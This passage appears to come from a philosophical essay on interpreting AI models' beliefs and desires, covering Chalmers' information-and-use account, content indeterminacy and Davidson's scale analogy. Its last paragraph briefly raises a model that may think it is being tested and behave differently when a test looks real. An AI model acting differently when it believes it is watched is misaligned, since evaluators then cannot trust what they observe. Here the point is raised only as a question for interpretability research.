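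Beliefs and desires can trade off against each other in this way. Suppose a model is exactly undecided about whether to screen a patient. One log might list a 10% risk of disease and weight a missed case nine times as heavily as a false alarm. Another might list a 20% risk and weight a missed case four times as heavily as a false alarm. Both logs explain the indecision, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1 and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

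Chalmers has an answer to this example because he follows Lewis in letting the interpreter use inner facts as well as behaviour. He expects a theory of what states represent to combine *information* (what a state varies with) and *use* (what it affects). Researchers could look for a state that changes with the patient's age and medical history but not with the cost of a mistake. If shifting that state also changed the model's decisions in the right way under different costs, it would be a good candidate for the model's estimate of the risk, and its value would be evidence for one log over the other.

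Information and use won't settle the content of every state. A state that responds to rabbits also responds to undetached rabbit parts, and it leads to the same actions under either description. Chalmers concedes that theories based on use often leave content indeterminate, and that nobody yet has a complete theory. The abstract allows either rejecting interpretationism or justifying constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation. Chalmers has moved some way towards rejecting interpretationism by admitting inner facts. He could also stipulate constraints, since he expects researchers to design new and more exact categories of attitude for AI systems. They could decide, for example, that a log should always use the simplest content that fits.

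Davidson could also accept more than one log. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. The choice between rabbits and undetached rabbit parts may matter no more than the choice of scale. But if one log records that a model thinks it is being tested and another records only that it finds the prompt artificial, the two lead to different predictions about how the model will behave when a test looks real, and researchers can find out which is right.
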